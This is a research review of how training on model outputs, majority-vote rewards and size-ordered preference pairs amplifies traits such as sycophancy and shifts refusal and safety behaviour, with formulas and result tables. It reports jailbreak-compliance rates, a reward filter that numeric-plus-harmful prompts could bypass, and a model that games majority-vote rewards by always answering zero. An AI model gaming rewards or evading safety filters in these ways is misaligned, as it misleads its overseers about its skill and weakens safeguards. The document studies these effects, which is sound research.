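The closest experiment to this is in *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022), which studies what happens when a model's outputs enter its successors' training data. It varied the sampling rule rather than the temperature. The paper's first example uses photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses, from a dataset with twice as many nurses. If a model always gives the most likely label, it calls all of them nurses, and the next model learns from data with an even larger majority of nurses. If the model samples its labels instead, it calls two thirds of them nurses, which preserves the original proportion.

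They then fine-tuned GPT-2 for 13 rounds to complete sentences, some of them toxic. Each round added 1,000 completions by people and 4,000 by the current model. One series used top-p sampling and the other used beam search, which follows several partial responses at once and returns the most probable complete one it finds. Beam search therefore resembles sampling whole responses at a very low temperature. Toxic text made up 14.5 percent of the model's output at the start. After 13 rounds it was still 14.5 percent with top-p sampling but had fallen to 11.5 percent with beam search. Sharpening would produce such a fall, because most completions were not toxic to begin with. The average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with top-p sampling.

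Toxicity is closer to a value than accuracy is, but it is a property of the wording, so it is weak evidence of which side a model takes. About 23 percent of the fresh human text was toxic, which raised the models' toxicity while beam search lowered it.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on such drift. Let δ be the most by which a trained model's bias can differ from the bias of its training data. If every round adds m human examples and k examples from the model, the total drift never exceeds

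δ(m + k)/m.

With four model examples for every human one, a δ of 3 points allows a drift of at most 15 points, however many rounds follow. The limit is infinite with no human examples, and it is of little use when δ is large. In an image-labelling task, 70 percent of the people in certain categories of photograph were labelled female, but the first model labelled 90 percent female, and after 16 rounds this rose to 97 percent. In categories with a male majority, the models moved towards "male", so the feedback exaggerated the existing majority in both cases.

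*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of language models, found less amplification. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy and a superstitious optimism they call "lucky". In the supervised finetuning (SFT) experiments, they trained each new model from the original weights, using only its predecessor's answers to requests for advice. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. A trait counted as amplified if, from the fourth round on, it scored at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

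With enough data, a trait could last for 20 rounds without getting stronger. The few increases were fragile. The lucky trait grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but with 26 it almost vanished by the sixth round. It did not grow in any of ten repeats of the successful run with new random seeds, while sycophancy grew in five of ten. Training on free-form documents instead of answers strengthened the trait in 12 of 270 trials. Stronger traits tended to come with less coherent text, and one lucky model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

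The formula predicts that a trait will persist at a temperature of 1, and imperfect copying could easily explain why a trait decays. Roe and colleagues varied the amount of data and the training settings, so their results leave open whether a trait would grow at a lower temperature. They cite a 2025 experiment by Wang and others in which a political bias grew as GPT-2 trained repeatedly on its own political articles. They also cite a proof by Ren and others that repeated training amplifies biases in a model's prior under certain assumptions.

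Roe and colleagues got a different result with DPO, where they always marked the latest model's answer as chosen and the original model's answer as rejected. They meant this fixed rule to represent users who prefer whatever the newest model says. Traits reliably grew when each round continued from the previous model, in some runs to an extreme, but mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model.

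The growth has the same cause as the exaggeration in Self-Rewarding PPO, since the implicit reward favours whatever distinguishes the current model from the original. Here the effect compounds because the current model also changes each round. In the exact solution, each round that continues from the current model multiplies the model's difference in log-odds from the original by 1 + 1/β. Suppose the original model shows a trait in 20 percent of its answers and the first trained model in 30 percent. With β = 1, the next three rounds raise the rate to 42, 68 and 95 percent. SPIN stabilises because its chosen responses are always the same demonstrations, whereas here the chosen responses move further from the original model's answers each round.

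If each round restarts from the original model, the multiplier is 1/β, and with β = 1 the rate stays at 30 percent. But Roe and colleagues also used β = 0.1, for which the exact solution would amplify the trait tenfold per round even with restarts. This most likely didn't happen because real training stops long before it reaches the exact solution. Restarting limits the total change to what one short round can achieve, whereas changes accumulate when each round continues from the previous round's model.

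### Rewarding the most common answer

Majority voting sharpens a model more aggressively than a low temperature. Zuo and others introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) in 2025 to improve a model on questions for which nobody has the answers. As Khattar, Rashid and colleagues describe it in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each step works as follows:

1. The model writes many responses to a question.
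2. A program extracts a short answer from each response.
3. The most common answer becomes the label.
4. Responses whose answer matches the label earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded responses more likely.

Majority voting rewards a model's most common answer without a person or judge model looking at the responses. This often works for mathematics, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while right answers match. On a question without a right answer, the same procedure rewards the model for giving the answer it already gives most often.

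Suppose again that a model supports a policy 70 percent of the time. In a vote among 64 responses, support wins more than 99.9 percent of the time. Under the general solution, the reward multiplies the odds of support by exp(1/β). Khattar and colleagues used no KL penalty, so β is zero and the exact solution gives the winning answer every time. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, support takes three rounds to rise from 70 to 99.9 percent, and more rounds if it starts at 51. The vote has the same end point from either start.

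A close vote adds an element of chance. If the split is 51/49, the less common answer wins about 39 percent of votes among 64 responses. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this sampling error from the error that arises when the model's most common answer is itself wrong. They prove that for two possible answers, the chance of a misleading vote is at most

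exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

where m is the number of responses and ρ the probability of the correct answer. More responses make the vote more reliable as a record of what the model usually says. They cannot correct a model that is usually wrong, and for contested questions they would only make its existing leaning win more consistently.

Chance early in training can permanently determine a model's answer. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models on multiple-choice knowledge questions and found that the models tended to settle on one answer to each question. In one set of runs, a single answer reached a probability of 95 percent on 1,792 questions, and none of those answers changed afterwards. When two answers start out close in probability, random variation in the first few votes largely determines which one wins. In a simulated example with eight responses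 per vote, the initial runner-up won 30 percent of the time. Because the answers share the network's weights, lowering the probability of an unpopular one can also lower that of a leading one. If the same happens on contested questions, retraining with a new random seed could reverse a model's stance wherever its first answers were nearly balanced.

### Mathematics questions mixed with other requests

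Khattar and colleagues studied how TTRL affects refusals in five small assistants: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. All five had already learned to refuse some requests in earlier post-training. Each question received 64 votes, sampled at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from three collections of jailbreak prompts. They classified the responses with LlamaGuard3-8B, a model that had no part in the training.

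In the first experiment, the models trained only on competition mathematics. Compliance changed by no more than 6 percentage points in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and collection. In the other combination, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's compliance fell from 35 percent to 5 percent.

In the second experiment, the researchers added about six harmful requests for every ten mathematics questions. In the third, they instead added 50 ordinary instructions from UltraFeedback, using its prompts but not its ratings. The next table shows how often the models complied with requests from JailbreakV-28k, a collection the researchers used as a test in all three experiments.

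| Model | Before training | After mathematics only | With harmful requests added | With ordinary instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% | 24% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama 1B | 9% | 7% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 5% | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama 8B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

The same starting model with the same voting rule could become much more or much less willing to comply, depending on the prompts. For the smallest Qwen model, the results ranged from 5 to 38 percent. Prompts also shaped some traits in the supervised experiments with Gemini, but here they had this effect without a teacher's responses.

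The results for the other two collections, with harmful requests from the same collection added to the training data, were more varied. The researchers call the second one Llama Artifacts because its prompts were designed to work on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model | WildJailbreak, before | WildJailbreak, after | Llama Artifacts, before | Llama Artifacts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
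| Qwen 0.5B | 41% | 3% | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 36% | 2% | 82% | 94% |
| Llama 1B | 6% | 1% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3B | 35% | 16% | 8% | 0% |
| Llama 8B | 3% | 0% | 90% | 88% |

Small differences in these tables mean little. Before training, the same 1-billion-parameter Llama complied with 6 percent of WildJailbreak requests in this experiment but 20 percent in the mathematics-only experiment. The large drops are harder to dismiss because they occurred in several models.

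Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL strengthens whichever behaviour dominates at the start, but the starting majority can't fully explain the results. Most of the models fit the conclusion, since they refused most requests at the start and refused more after training. The larger Qwen model also fits, as its compliance with the Llama Artifacts requests rose from 82 to 94 percent. But two other models that mostly complied at the start did not become more compliant. The smaller Qwen model fell from 74 percent compliance to zero, and the largest Llama model stayed at about 90 percent.

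One proposed explanation is that training on ordinary instructions made the models better at following instructions in general, including harmful ones. Earlier studies support this, since they found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. It is less clear how majority voting would teach a model to follow instructions, because good answers to an open-ended request rarely end the same way. Repeating the training with randomly assigned rewards would show whether the votes mattered or whether training on such prompts was enough.

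Adding harmful requests also reduced the models' gains in mathematics. The larger Qwen model reached 37.7 percent accuracy after training on mathematics alone and between 32.3 and 36.0 percent with harmful requests mixed in. The largest Llama model fell from 14.0 percent to zero in one case. According to the training logs, some models had begun to use the same phrases for every problem. The smallest Llama often wrote "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0", and a model that always answers zero receives the full reward because its answers all match.

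### How the extraction rule favoured refusals

The answer-extraction program explains much of what the starting majority does not. It took the final token of each response as the answer, which is reasonable in mathematics because a solution usually ends with its result. Refusals tend to end in a few standard ways, such as an apology or a statement that the model cannot comply, while responses that comply with a harmful request end in whatever word the content requires. Khattar and colleagues argue that refusals grew more strongly than compliance because the votes for refusing were concentrated on a few final tokens and the votes for complying were scattered over many.

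Some arithmetic shows that this could even let a minority win. Suppose a model complies in 47 of 64 responses and refuses in 17, close to the smaller Qwen model's 74 percent. If all the refusals end with the same token and the compliant responses are spread evenly over ten endings, refusal gets 17 votes and no other label gets more than 5. The refusals earn the reward although compliant responses outnumber them almost three to one. More generally, refusals with a share q of the responses beat compliant ones spread evenly over k endings whenever

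q > 1/(k + 1).

With ten endings, refusals win the vote if they make up just over 9 percent of responses. The largest Llama model refused about 10 percent of the Llama Artifacts requests, which would make the vote nearly a tie under these assumptions and might explain why the model barely changed. The larger Qwen model refused 18 percent and still moved towards compliance, so either many of its compliant responses shared an ending or its refusals ended in different ways. Counting the final tokens in each model's responses would show whether these explanations are right.

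The rule determined which side of a normative choice earned the reward, although nobody designed it to make models more cautious. If the program had first sorted responses into refusals and everything else, the 47 compliant responses in the example would have won, and training would have pushed the model towards full compliance.

Khattar and colleagues also tried two alternatives. In one, any response without a number received an empty label, so refusals all agreed with each other and with any compliant response without a number. In preliminary runs with the larger Qwen model, this strengthened refusals more than the final-token rule did, and the effect grew with the share of harmful requests. The effect did not appear consistently across models and collections. It may occur because compliant responses are more likely to include numbers, for example in a list of steps, and so fall outside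 the empty-label majority.

The other alternative was a filter that gave no reward when the winning label was not a number. With the smaller Qwen model and JailbreakV-28k requests, training no longer increased refusals or reduced performance in mathematics. The harmful requests were still in the training data, but the model was no longer rewarded for answering them consistently. However, the filter checks only whether the winning label is a number, and the researchers found that prompts designed to produce a numerical answer alongside a harmful one could get past it.

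## Preference pairs made from a larger and a smaller model

Unlike majority voting, delta learning assigns preferences without regard to what the responses contain. Geng and colleagues always preferred the response from the larger of two models in the same family. The implicit reward, log(p_large/p_small), includes every difference between the two models, wanted or not, so it depends as much on the rejected model as on the chosen one.

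### Why the difference sets the direction

Each step of DPO changes the model's weights in proportion to

β σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)) · [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)],

where r̂(y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the model's current implicit reward. The factor in front of the bracket affects only the size of the step. The bracket gives the direction, and whatever the two gradients have in common cancels.

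A model with a single weight w can illustrate Geng and colleagues' experiment on bold section headings. Suppose the probability π(y) of a response y with n(y) headings is proportional to h(y)·exp(w·n(y)), where h(y) covers everything else about the response. The gradient of log π(y) with respect to w is then n(y) − n̄, where n̄ is the model's current average number of headings. SFT on a response changes w in proportion to this difference. In a preference pair, n̄ cancels, leaving n(y⁺) − n(y⁻).

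| Training | Initial push on w | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.9 |
| SFT on nine headings | 9 − 5.9 = +3.1 | 24.6 |
| SFT on three headings | 3 − 5.9 = −2.9 | 4.4 |
| SFT on two headings | 2 − 5.9 = −3.9 | 2.9 |
| DPO, three over two | 3 − 2 = +1 | 81.1 |
| DPO, two over three | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1.1 |
| DPO, three over three | 0 | 6.1 |

The one-weight model predicts the direction of the change correctly in every row, but not its size. It predicts that SFT on responses with nine headings would stop at nine, and it doesn't explain why the number rose to 24.6. The jump to 81.1 in preference training is easier to explain. Every pair favoured more headings, so nothing in the loss limited their number, and the language model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading.

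### From headings to a full recipe

For the full-scale test, Geng and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Training it on pairs from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters raised the average to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 pairs, which GPT-4o had judged, raised it to 63.0. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged only 57.5, so the trained model scored well above both models that generated its pairs. Pairs from the 1.5- and 0.5-billion-parameter models still raised the average to 59.3, although the chosen responses came from a model that averaged 45.8. The 63.4 is the best of five random seeds, a practice that Tülu 3's developers also followed.

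The larger model's response was usually the better one. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the 3B and 1.5B pairs, it agreed with the size labels on 80.5 percent of them, and a model trained on its labels scored 62.9. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared size labels with known correct answers. By exact matching, only 18 to 24 percent of the pairs had one correct and one wrong response, since in most of the others both were wrong. Among the pairs with one correct response, the size label was right 85 to 89 percent of the time for search tasks but only about 66 percent for reasoning.

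The recipe does not always work. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, rewrote the responses in a judged dataset with five pairs of larger and smaller models. Training on the original judged data raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score by 4.8 points, while training on the size-ordered versions lowered it by 0.1 on average. Geng and colleagues had matched the judged data on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, so the outcome seems to depend on the model being trained and the pair that generates the responses. *Olmo 3* reports that the method improved a model in a full pipeline, while supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses made the model worse on every task.

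### What the theorem proves

Geng and colleagues also prove that the difference between two weak teachers can improve a stronger student, in a setting far simpler than a language model. Each input x is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers. Its correct label is 1 if θ\*·x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, where θ\* is a fixed vector. The student and both teachers apply the same rule, but each uses its own vector in place of θ\*. A model labels an input correctly with probability 1 − arccos(α)/π, where α is the cosine of the angle between its vector and θ\*.

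Training makes the better teacher's label more probable and the worse teacher's label less probable. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. On average, each step moves the student along

v = θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖,

where θ_c belongs to the better teacher and θ_r to the worse. The student improves, with high probability, if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · n.

Here α₀ is the student's own cosine, and n measures how far v points in the direction of the student's existing errors. In high dimensions two random directions are almost perpendicular, so n is close to zero for most pairs of teachers. For a student that is right 80 percent of the time and teachers that are right 70 and 60 percent, 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90 percent of teacher pairs to help. Training also has to stop before the teachers' errors dominate.

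The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, labels that a linear rule can separate, and a simplified loss with no reference model. Its corollary about "most pairs" also assumes that the teachers' errors are drawn at random. This last assumption matters most for values, and two models from one family don't satisfy it, because they share much of their training and may well differ systematically.

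The same algebra applies to values. Let u be a direction perpendicular to θ\* that represents caution. The step's component along u is cos(θ_c, u) − cos(θ_r, u), which has the same form as α_c − α_r. If the better teacher is also more cautious, training pushes the student towards caution for the same reason that it pushes the student towards accuracy, although the push towards caution counts as noise in the theorem.

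### What else separates a large model from a small one

Curci and colleagues calculate how well a single feature of a response predicts its label. If the chosen model shows the feature in a share p_c of its responses and the rejected model in a share p_r, a guess based on that feature alone is right with probability

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

More data doesn't make the models' habits less predictive of the label, because the same two models write every pair. Suppose the larger model refuses 60 percent of borderline requests and the smaller one refuses 40 percent. Refusal then predicts the label for 60 percent of borderline prompts. If these prompts make up 1 percent of the data and neither model refuses anything else, refusal predicts only 50.1 percent of all labels, and an audit of the whole dataset would probably miss the pattern.

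Differences between the two models can also cancel out across the dataset. A larger model might refuse harmful requests more often than the smaller one and harmless requests less often. Refusal might then not predict which model wrote a response overall, but a student could still learn both tendencies because it can tell the two kinds of request apart.

Whether the larger model writes longer responses depends on which models are paired. In Curci and colleagues' data, Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82 percent of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, and Gemma 2 27B did so in 87 percent of its pairs with the 9B version. But OLMo 2 32B wrote the longer response in only 44 percent of its pairs with the 1B version. Geng and colleagues' chosen responses were also shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777 for the best pair), perhaps because the smallest models sometimes repeat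 themselves until they reach the length limit. Always preferring the larger model's response can therefore reward long answers in one model family and short ones in another. Both groups used a version of DPO that divides by response length, which weakens the effect of length on training.

Formatting can reveal almost perfectly which model wrote an answer. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems, using eleven features such as bold type and hash signs. Given a chosen and a rejected answer picked at random, it ranked the chosen one higher 83 percent of the time for a pair of OLMo 2 models and 100 percent of the time for another pair of models. They attribute the poor benchmark results to such shortcuts, but they did not remove the features and retrain. Drawing responses from nine models instead of two, still without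 a judge, improved the average score for three of four student models.

Researchers have studied hedging and tone less. Geng and colleagues examined pairs by hand and found no difference that held across all of them. The larger model sometimes gave more detail, or explained its reasoning where the smaller one gave only an answer.

They did measure safety. The next table gives average resistance to jailbreaks on three benchmarks, where the student started at 90.1.

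| Pair | Larger model | Smaller model | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |

Geng and colleagues suggest that the first student became easy to jailbreak because the larger Qwen model is easier to jailbreak than the smaller one. This fits the theory, but the Llama pair doesn't, because its larger model resisted jailbreaks better than its smaller one and the student still lost 8 points. The judged Tülu 3 pairs also lowered resistance, to 79.1, so the prompts that all four datasets share may have caused part of every drop. The student's refusals of plainly unsafe requests hardly changed, although the larger model refused more often in all three pairs. The student already refused 96 percent of these requests, so that rate could not rise much.

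### Changing only the negatives

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the exact solution of DPO multiplies the reference model's probabilities by (p_chosen/p_rejected)^{1/β}, up to a constant for each prompt. Changing the model that writes the rejected responses therefore changes the target, even if every chosen response stays the same. Suppose β is 1, and the larger model and the student before training (the reference model) both support immigration in 30 percent of their answers. If the model that writes the rejected responses supports it in 15 percent of its answers, the student's support rises to 51 percent. If that model supports it in 40 percent, the student's support falls to 22 percent.

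Yet Pan and colleagues found that, with the chosen responses fixed, the quality of the rejected responses made little difference to performance. They point out that two sets of rejected responses have similar effects if they differ only in responses that the model that wrote the chosen ones seldom produces. Geng and colleagues' results suggest another reason. Across 21 pairs of Qwen models, performance rose with the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, but making the rejected responses worse than that added nothing. Smaller gaps can do harm. When the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones, the student ended up worse than before training.

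The loss function also gives rejected responses a large role. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that a logarithm gets steeper as a probability shrinks, so the rejected response can come to dominate the update. Probability may then move to responses outside the data, as it did in self-play training.

Most of this work measured only skill. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) kept the model that wrote the rejected responses fixed, varied the model that wrote the chosen ones, and tested the student on mathematics, science and code. In a separate test on mathematics, training the student to prefer wrong solutions to correct ones still improved it slightly, so even the skill it learns may not be the one the labels suggest.

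*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* comes closest to measuring a value. In its test, the model answers a factual question correctly, the user objects, and the researchers count how often the model switches to a wrong answer. They kept the prompts and the model that wrote the chosen responses the same, and changed the model that wrote the rejected ones. Before training, the student, an Olmo 3 model, switched 12.5 percent of the time.

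| Chosen model (own rate) | Rejected model (own rate) | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |

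With the same model writing the chosen responses, changing only the negatives raised the student's result from 15.8 to 38.1 percent. This is good evidence that negatives can be a source of something like a value, although each figure comes from one training run.

The researchers attribute the result to the teachers' own sycophancy. Across all their teacher pairs, the logarithm of the ratio of the teachers' rates explains 76 percent of the variation in the students' rates. Individual pairs fit less well. Qwen3-14B gives in less often than Qwen3-4B, so using it as the rejected model should have made the student more sycophantic, but it made the student much less so. When Qwen3-14B was the chosen model instead, the student's rate should have fallen, but it nearly doubled. The two smaller Llama models have almost the same sycophancy rate but produced clearly different students.

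In all of these rows, a wider gap in size went with more sycophancy. The student may be learning something broader that grows with model size, such as responsiveness to whatever the user says, which is counted as giving in on the test. But size doesn't fully explain the results. Choosing OLMo 2 32B over the more sycophantic 7B left the student at 11.9 percent, and reversing the order raised it to 17.9 percent.

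The effect also depends on how the user objects. The figures above are averages over eleven objections that name no alternative, such as "Are you sure?" When the user named a particular wrong answer, the student gave in 97.5 percent of the time before training and about 98 or 99 percent of the time after training with any of the three Qwen3-32B pairs.

### An experiment on stances

None of these studies changed only the negatives and then measured which side a model takes or how it ranks competing values. A direct test could use negatives with a known difference in stance:

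1. Fine-tune two copies of one small model, one on WildChat and one on Alpaca. In *Value Drifts*, this choice moved support for immigration by 23 to 27 points.
2. Have both copies answer the same prompts, and pair each set of answers with the same chosen responses from a larger model.
3. Train the same starting model on each set of pairs, with the same settings and several random seeds.
4. Measure stances on the 550 questions from *Value Drifts*, rankings on the value dilemmas without refusals, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests.

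The formula predicts that the student trained against the WildChat copy will give fewer neutral answers than the other student. Because the two copies' answers would also differ in length and style, a second version of the experiment should keep only pairs in which those features match. A third should leave out every prompt on the tested topics, to test whether a student can pick up a stance from answers on unrelated topics. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 pairs in four to six hours on one server, so running all three versions with three seeds each would take roughly three to five days.

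## Tracing the Olmo models' values to their preference pairs

To test whether particular preference pairs taught a model a value, a researcher needs the pairs, a copy of the model from just before it trained on them, and the training code. Few developers release all three. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that builds the Olmo models, says its releases let anyone read each chosen and rejected response, edit some of them, retrain from the official checkpoint and compare the result with the official model. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this with Olmo's data, and Sun and colleagues used the checkpoints to follow a model's values from one training stage to the next.

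### Which pairs had a judge

The preference pairs for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, were all size-ordered, while those for the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, also included other kinds. According to *Olmo 3*, Instruct's data has 259,922 prompts.

| Pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct | Approximate number | What decides the order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 125,000 | Model size |
| Responses from a pool of models | 125,000 | Scores from GPT-4.1 |
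| Final turn of a longer conversation | 10,000 | GPT-4o over GPT-3.5, or Qwen3 32B over 0.6B |

Only the pairs that GPT-4.1 scored had a judge, and even in those the developers created much of the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. A model trained on pairs that GPT-4.1 scored from a pool of mostly strong models averaged 55.4 on nine benchmarks, no better than one trained on the Olmo 2 data (55.5). The developers then included responses from weaker models in every pool and always used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one, which raised the average to 57.4. Training on size-ordered pairs alone gave 57.6, and training on both kinds gave 60.4. These benchmarks measure skills and chat quality, so they don't show which kind of pair changed the model's values more.

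About 10 percent of the prompts come from three safety datasets. On these prompts, the size rule rewards refusal when the larger Qwen model refuses and the smaller one complies, and compliance when the reverse happens. Nobody decided which case should be more common. To discourage long answers, the developers also dropped chat pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This filter may have removed many pairs that paired a two-sentence refusal with a full answer, regardless of which response was marked as preferred.

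### Values at each stage of training

Sun and colleagues ran the value-ranking test described earlier on five versions of the 7-billion-parameter chat model. These were the base model, the model after SFT on Think's data (from which Instruct continues), and the model after each of Instruct's own three stages of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

*Where do LLM values come from* loosely sorts the values into safe ones, such as age-appropriateness and responsiveness to trauma, and non-safe ones, such as luxury, goal orientation and sexual freedom. The base model favoured the non-safe values. SFT moved the safe ones up the ranking, which the paper attributes to safety demonstrations in the data. DPO moved them down again, and the finished model gave them little priority. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking least.

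*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) supports this account with a more direct measure, how often a model's answers to harmful requests are unsafe. The table gives the rates on two sets of such requests.

| Olmo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct after all stages | 3.9% | 9.8% |
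| Think after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think after all stages | 7.6% | 15.3% |

DPO raised the rate in both versions, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. Think's DPO stage used only pairs ordered by model size, so a fixed rule was enough to make the model less safe, without a judge that favoured compliance. The rise may have been modest, though, because the finished Think model's rates are close to those after SFT.

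Ai2's own safety average shows a less consistent pattern. For the 7B chat model, it barely changed during DPO, from 89.5 to 89.9, then fell to 87.6 after reinforcement learning. For the 32B model, it fell from 92.1 to 88.9 during DPO, then recovered slightly. The size of the decline depends on what a benchmark measures, because an average that also includes scores for answering harmless requests can stay level while refusals become rarer.

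*Olmo 3* reports that 49,950 of the 171,950 prompts in Instruct's reinforcement learning were general chat, and that a Qwen3 32B judge scored the responses to them. This contradicts Sun and colleagues' suggestion that reinforcement learning changed little because a program checked all the answers. The developers also left out the usual KL penalty, so a pull towards the reference model can't explain the small change either.

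Rewards from a program can change a model's safety considerably. Ai2 trained versions of Olmo 3 by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0 percent of SORRY-Bench requests. Rewards for following precise instructions, which a program checks, lowered this rate to 10.3 percent. Coding rewards lowered it to 25.7 percent and mathematics rewards to 35.1 percent, while judge-scored chat raised it to 55.7 percent. Some of the declines may come from unhelpful answers rather than refusals. The small change in the chat model probably has more to do with how much SFT and DPO had already shaped it than with the type of reward.

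### Predicting the change from the pairs

Sun and colleagues then tried to predict the effect of DPO from the SFT model and the preference pairs alone. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the SFT model on both responses in each pair, and subtract its activations on the rejected response from those on the chosen one.
2. For each value, use the test's example answers to find a direction in the activations that represents the value.
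3. Take the dot product of each pair's difference with the value's direction, and average over the pairs.
4. Rank the values by this average, and compare the ranking with the changes measured after training.

In symbols, the score for value k is

s_k = average over pairs of [a(x,y⁺) − a(x,y⁻)] · v_k,

where a is the activation and v_k the direction for the value. For Olmo's DPO stage, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.741. This is a strong result for a method that involves no training, although it leaves about 45 percent of the variance in the ranks unexplained.

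The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The value directions share a large common component, so a dataset can score above zero on nearly every value even if half of those values fall after training. The method can therefore predict that trauma responsiveness will fall relative to luxury, but not how large the change will be or whether the model will become dangerous.

Using 1 percent of a dataset gave similar predictions, so the signal must be spread widely through the data. This fits the earlier finding that deleting a modest share of examples often doesn't remove a behaviour.

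Examples that push the model in opposite directions partly cancel out. Training the SFT model on only the safer half of WildChat made it safer than training it on the whole dataset. Likewise, DPO on only the less safe half of a helpfulness dataset made the model even less safe than DPO on all of it. Training on only the half that opposed the overall trend changed the model less, and less predictably. A dataset's average is therefore a useful guide to the direction of change, but it doesn't show how strongly or consistently the examples push.

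### How much of the change is refusal

Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO was in one trait, as Olmo became less willing to refuse. The method may therefore have detected fewer separate changes in the data than the high correlation across 265 values suggests.

A value's refusal score is the share of its top-rated example answers that are refusals. Suppose this share is 60 percent for intellectual property rights and zero for luxury. A model that refuses less often, but changes in no other way, will score lower on intellectual property rights and higher on luxury. Across all 265 values, this change alone moves values with high refusal scores down the ranking and values with low refusal scores up.

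The activation method still adds some information, because refusal scores alone don't show whether a dataset will make refusals more or less common. For some of the other models the researchers trained, its predictions were also better than refusal scores could explain. But for Olmo's DPO stage, much of what it predicted may simply be that refusals would fall.

The same problem affects comparisons between finished models. The value rankings of Anthropic's Claude models have a strong positive correlation with the refusal scores, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 have a strong negative one. Much of the difference between these models lies in how often they decline a request, but the rankings alone might suggest that they have very different moral outlooks.

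The second version of the test uses only queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse. The changes it measured still correlated with the original refusal scores, but less strongly. One explanation is a general tendency towards caution that affects both whether a model answers and how. Another is that the 265 labels overlap so much that they describe only a few independent traits. The activations support both explanations, since the value directions vary mainly along two axes, one from safe to non-safe and the other from emotion to logic. Predictions using only the main axes were sometimes slightly better than those using the full directions.

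Another difficulty is that Olmo's values had already changed during SFT, so DPO acted on a model with strong tendencies. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reduces this problem by filtering the SFT data. A Qwen model flagged any of 50,000 demonstrations from the Tülu 3 collection that were relevant to at least one of 66 values, and the researchers fine-tuned base models on 19,748 of the unflagged ones before starting DPO. This filtering may not make the starting model neutral, however, since Rosser and Lee found that training on coding problems alone gave an Olmo model a liberal lean.

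### When the chosen response is safer and the model becomes less safe

One of the method's failures came when the researchers trained Olmo's SFT model with DPO on human-labelled pairs about harmlessness, in which the chosen response was safer than the rejected one. The activation differences pointed towards more safety, but the trained model became less safe. According to *Where do LLM values come from*, the chosen responses were still far less safe than what the model would have written itself.

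This complicates the delta learning account, in which only the difference between the two responses sets the direction of training. The DPO loss depends only on how much training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so it does not constrain the probability of other responses, such as the model's own refusals.

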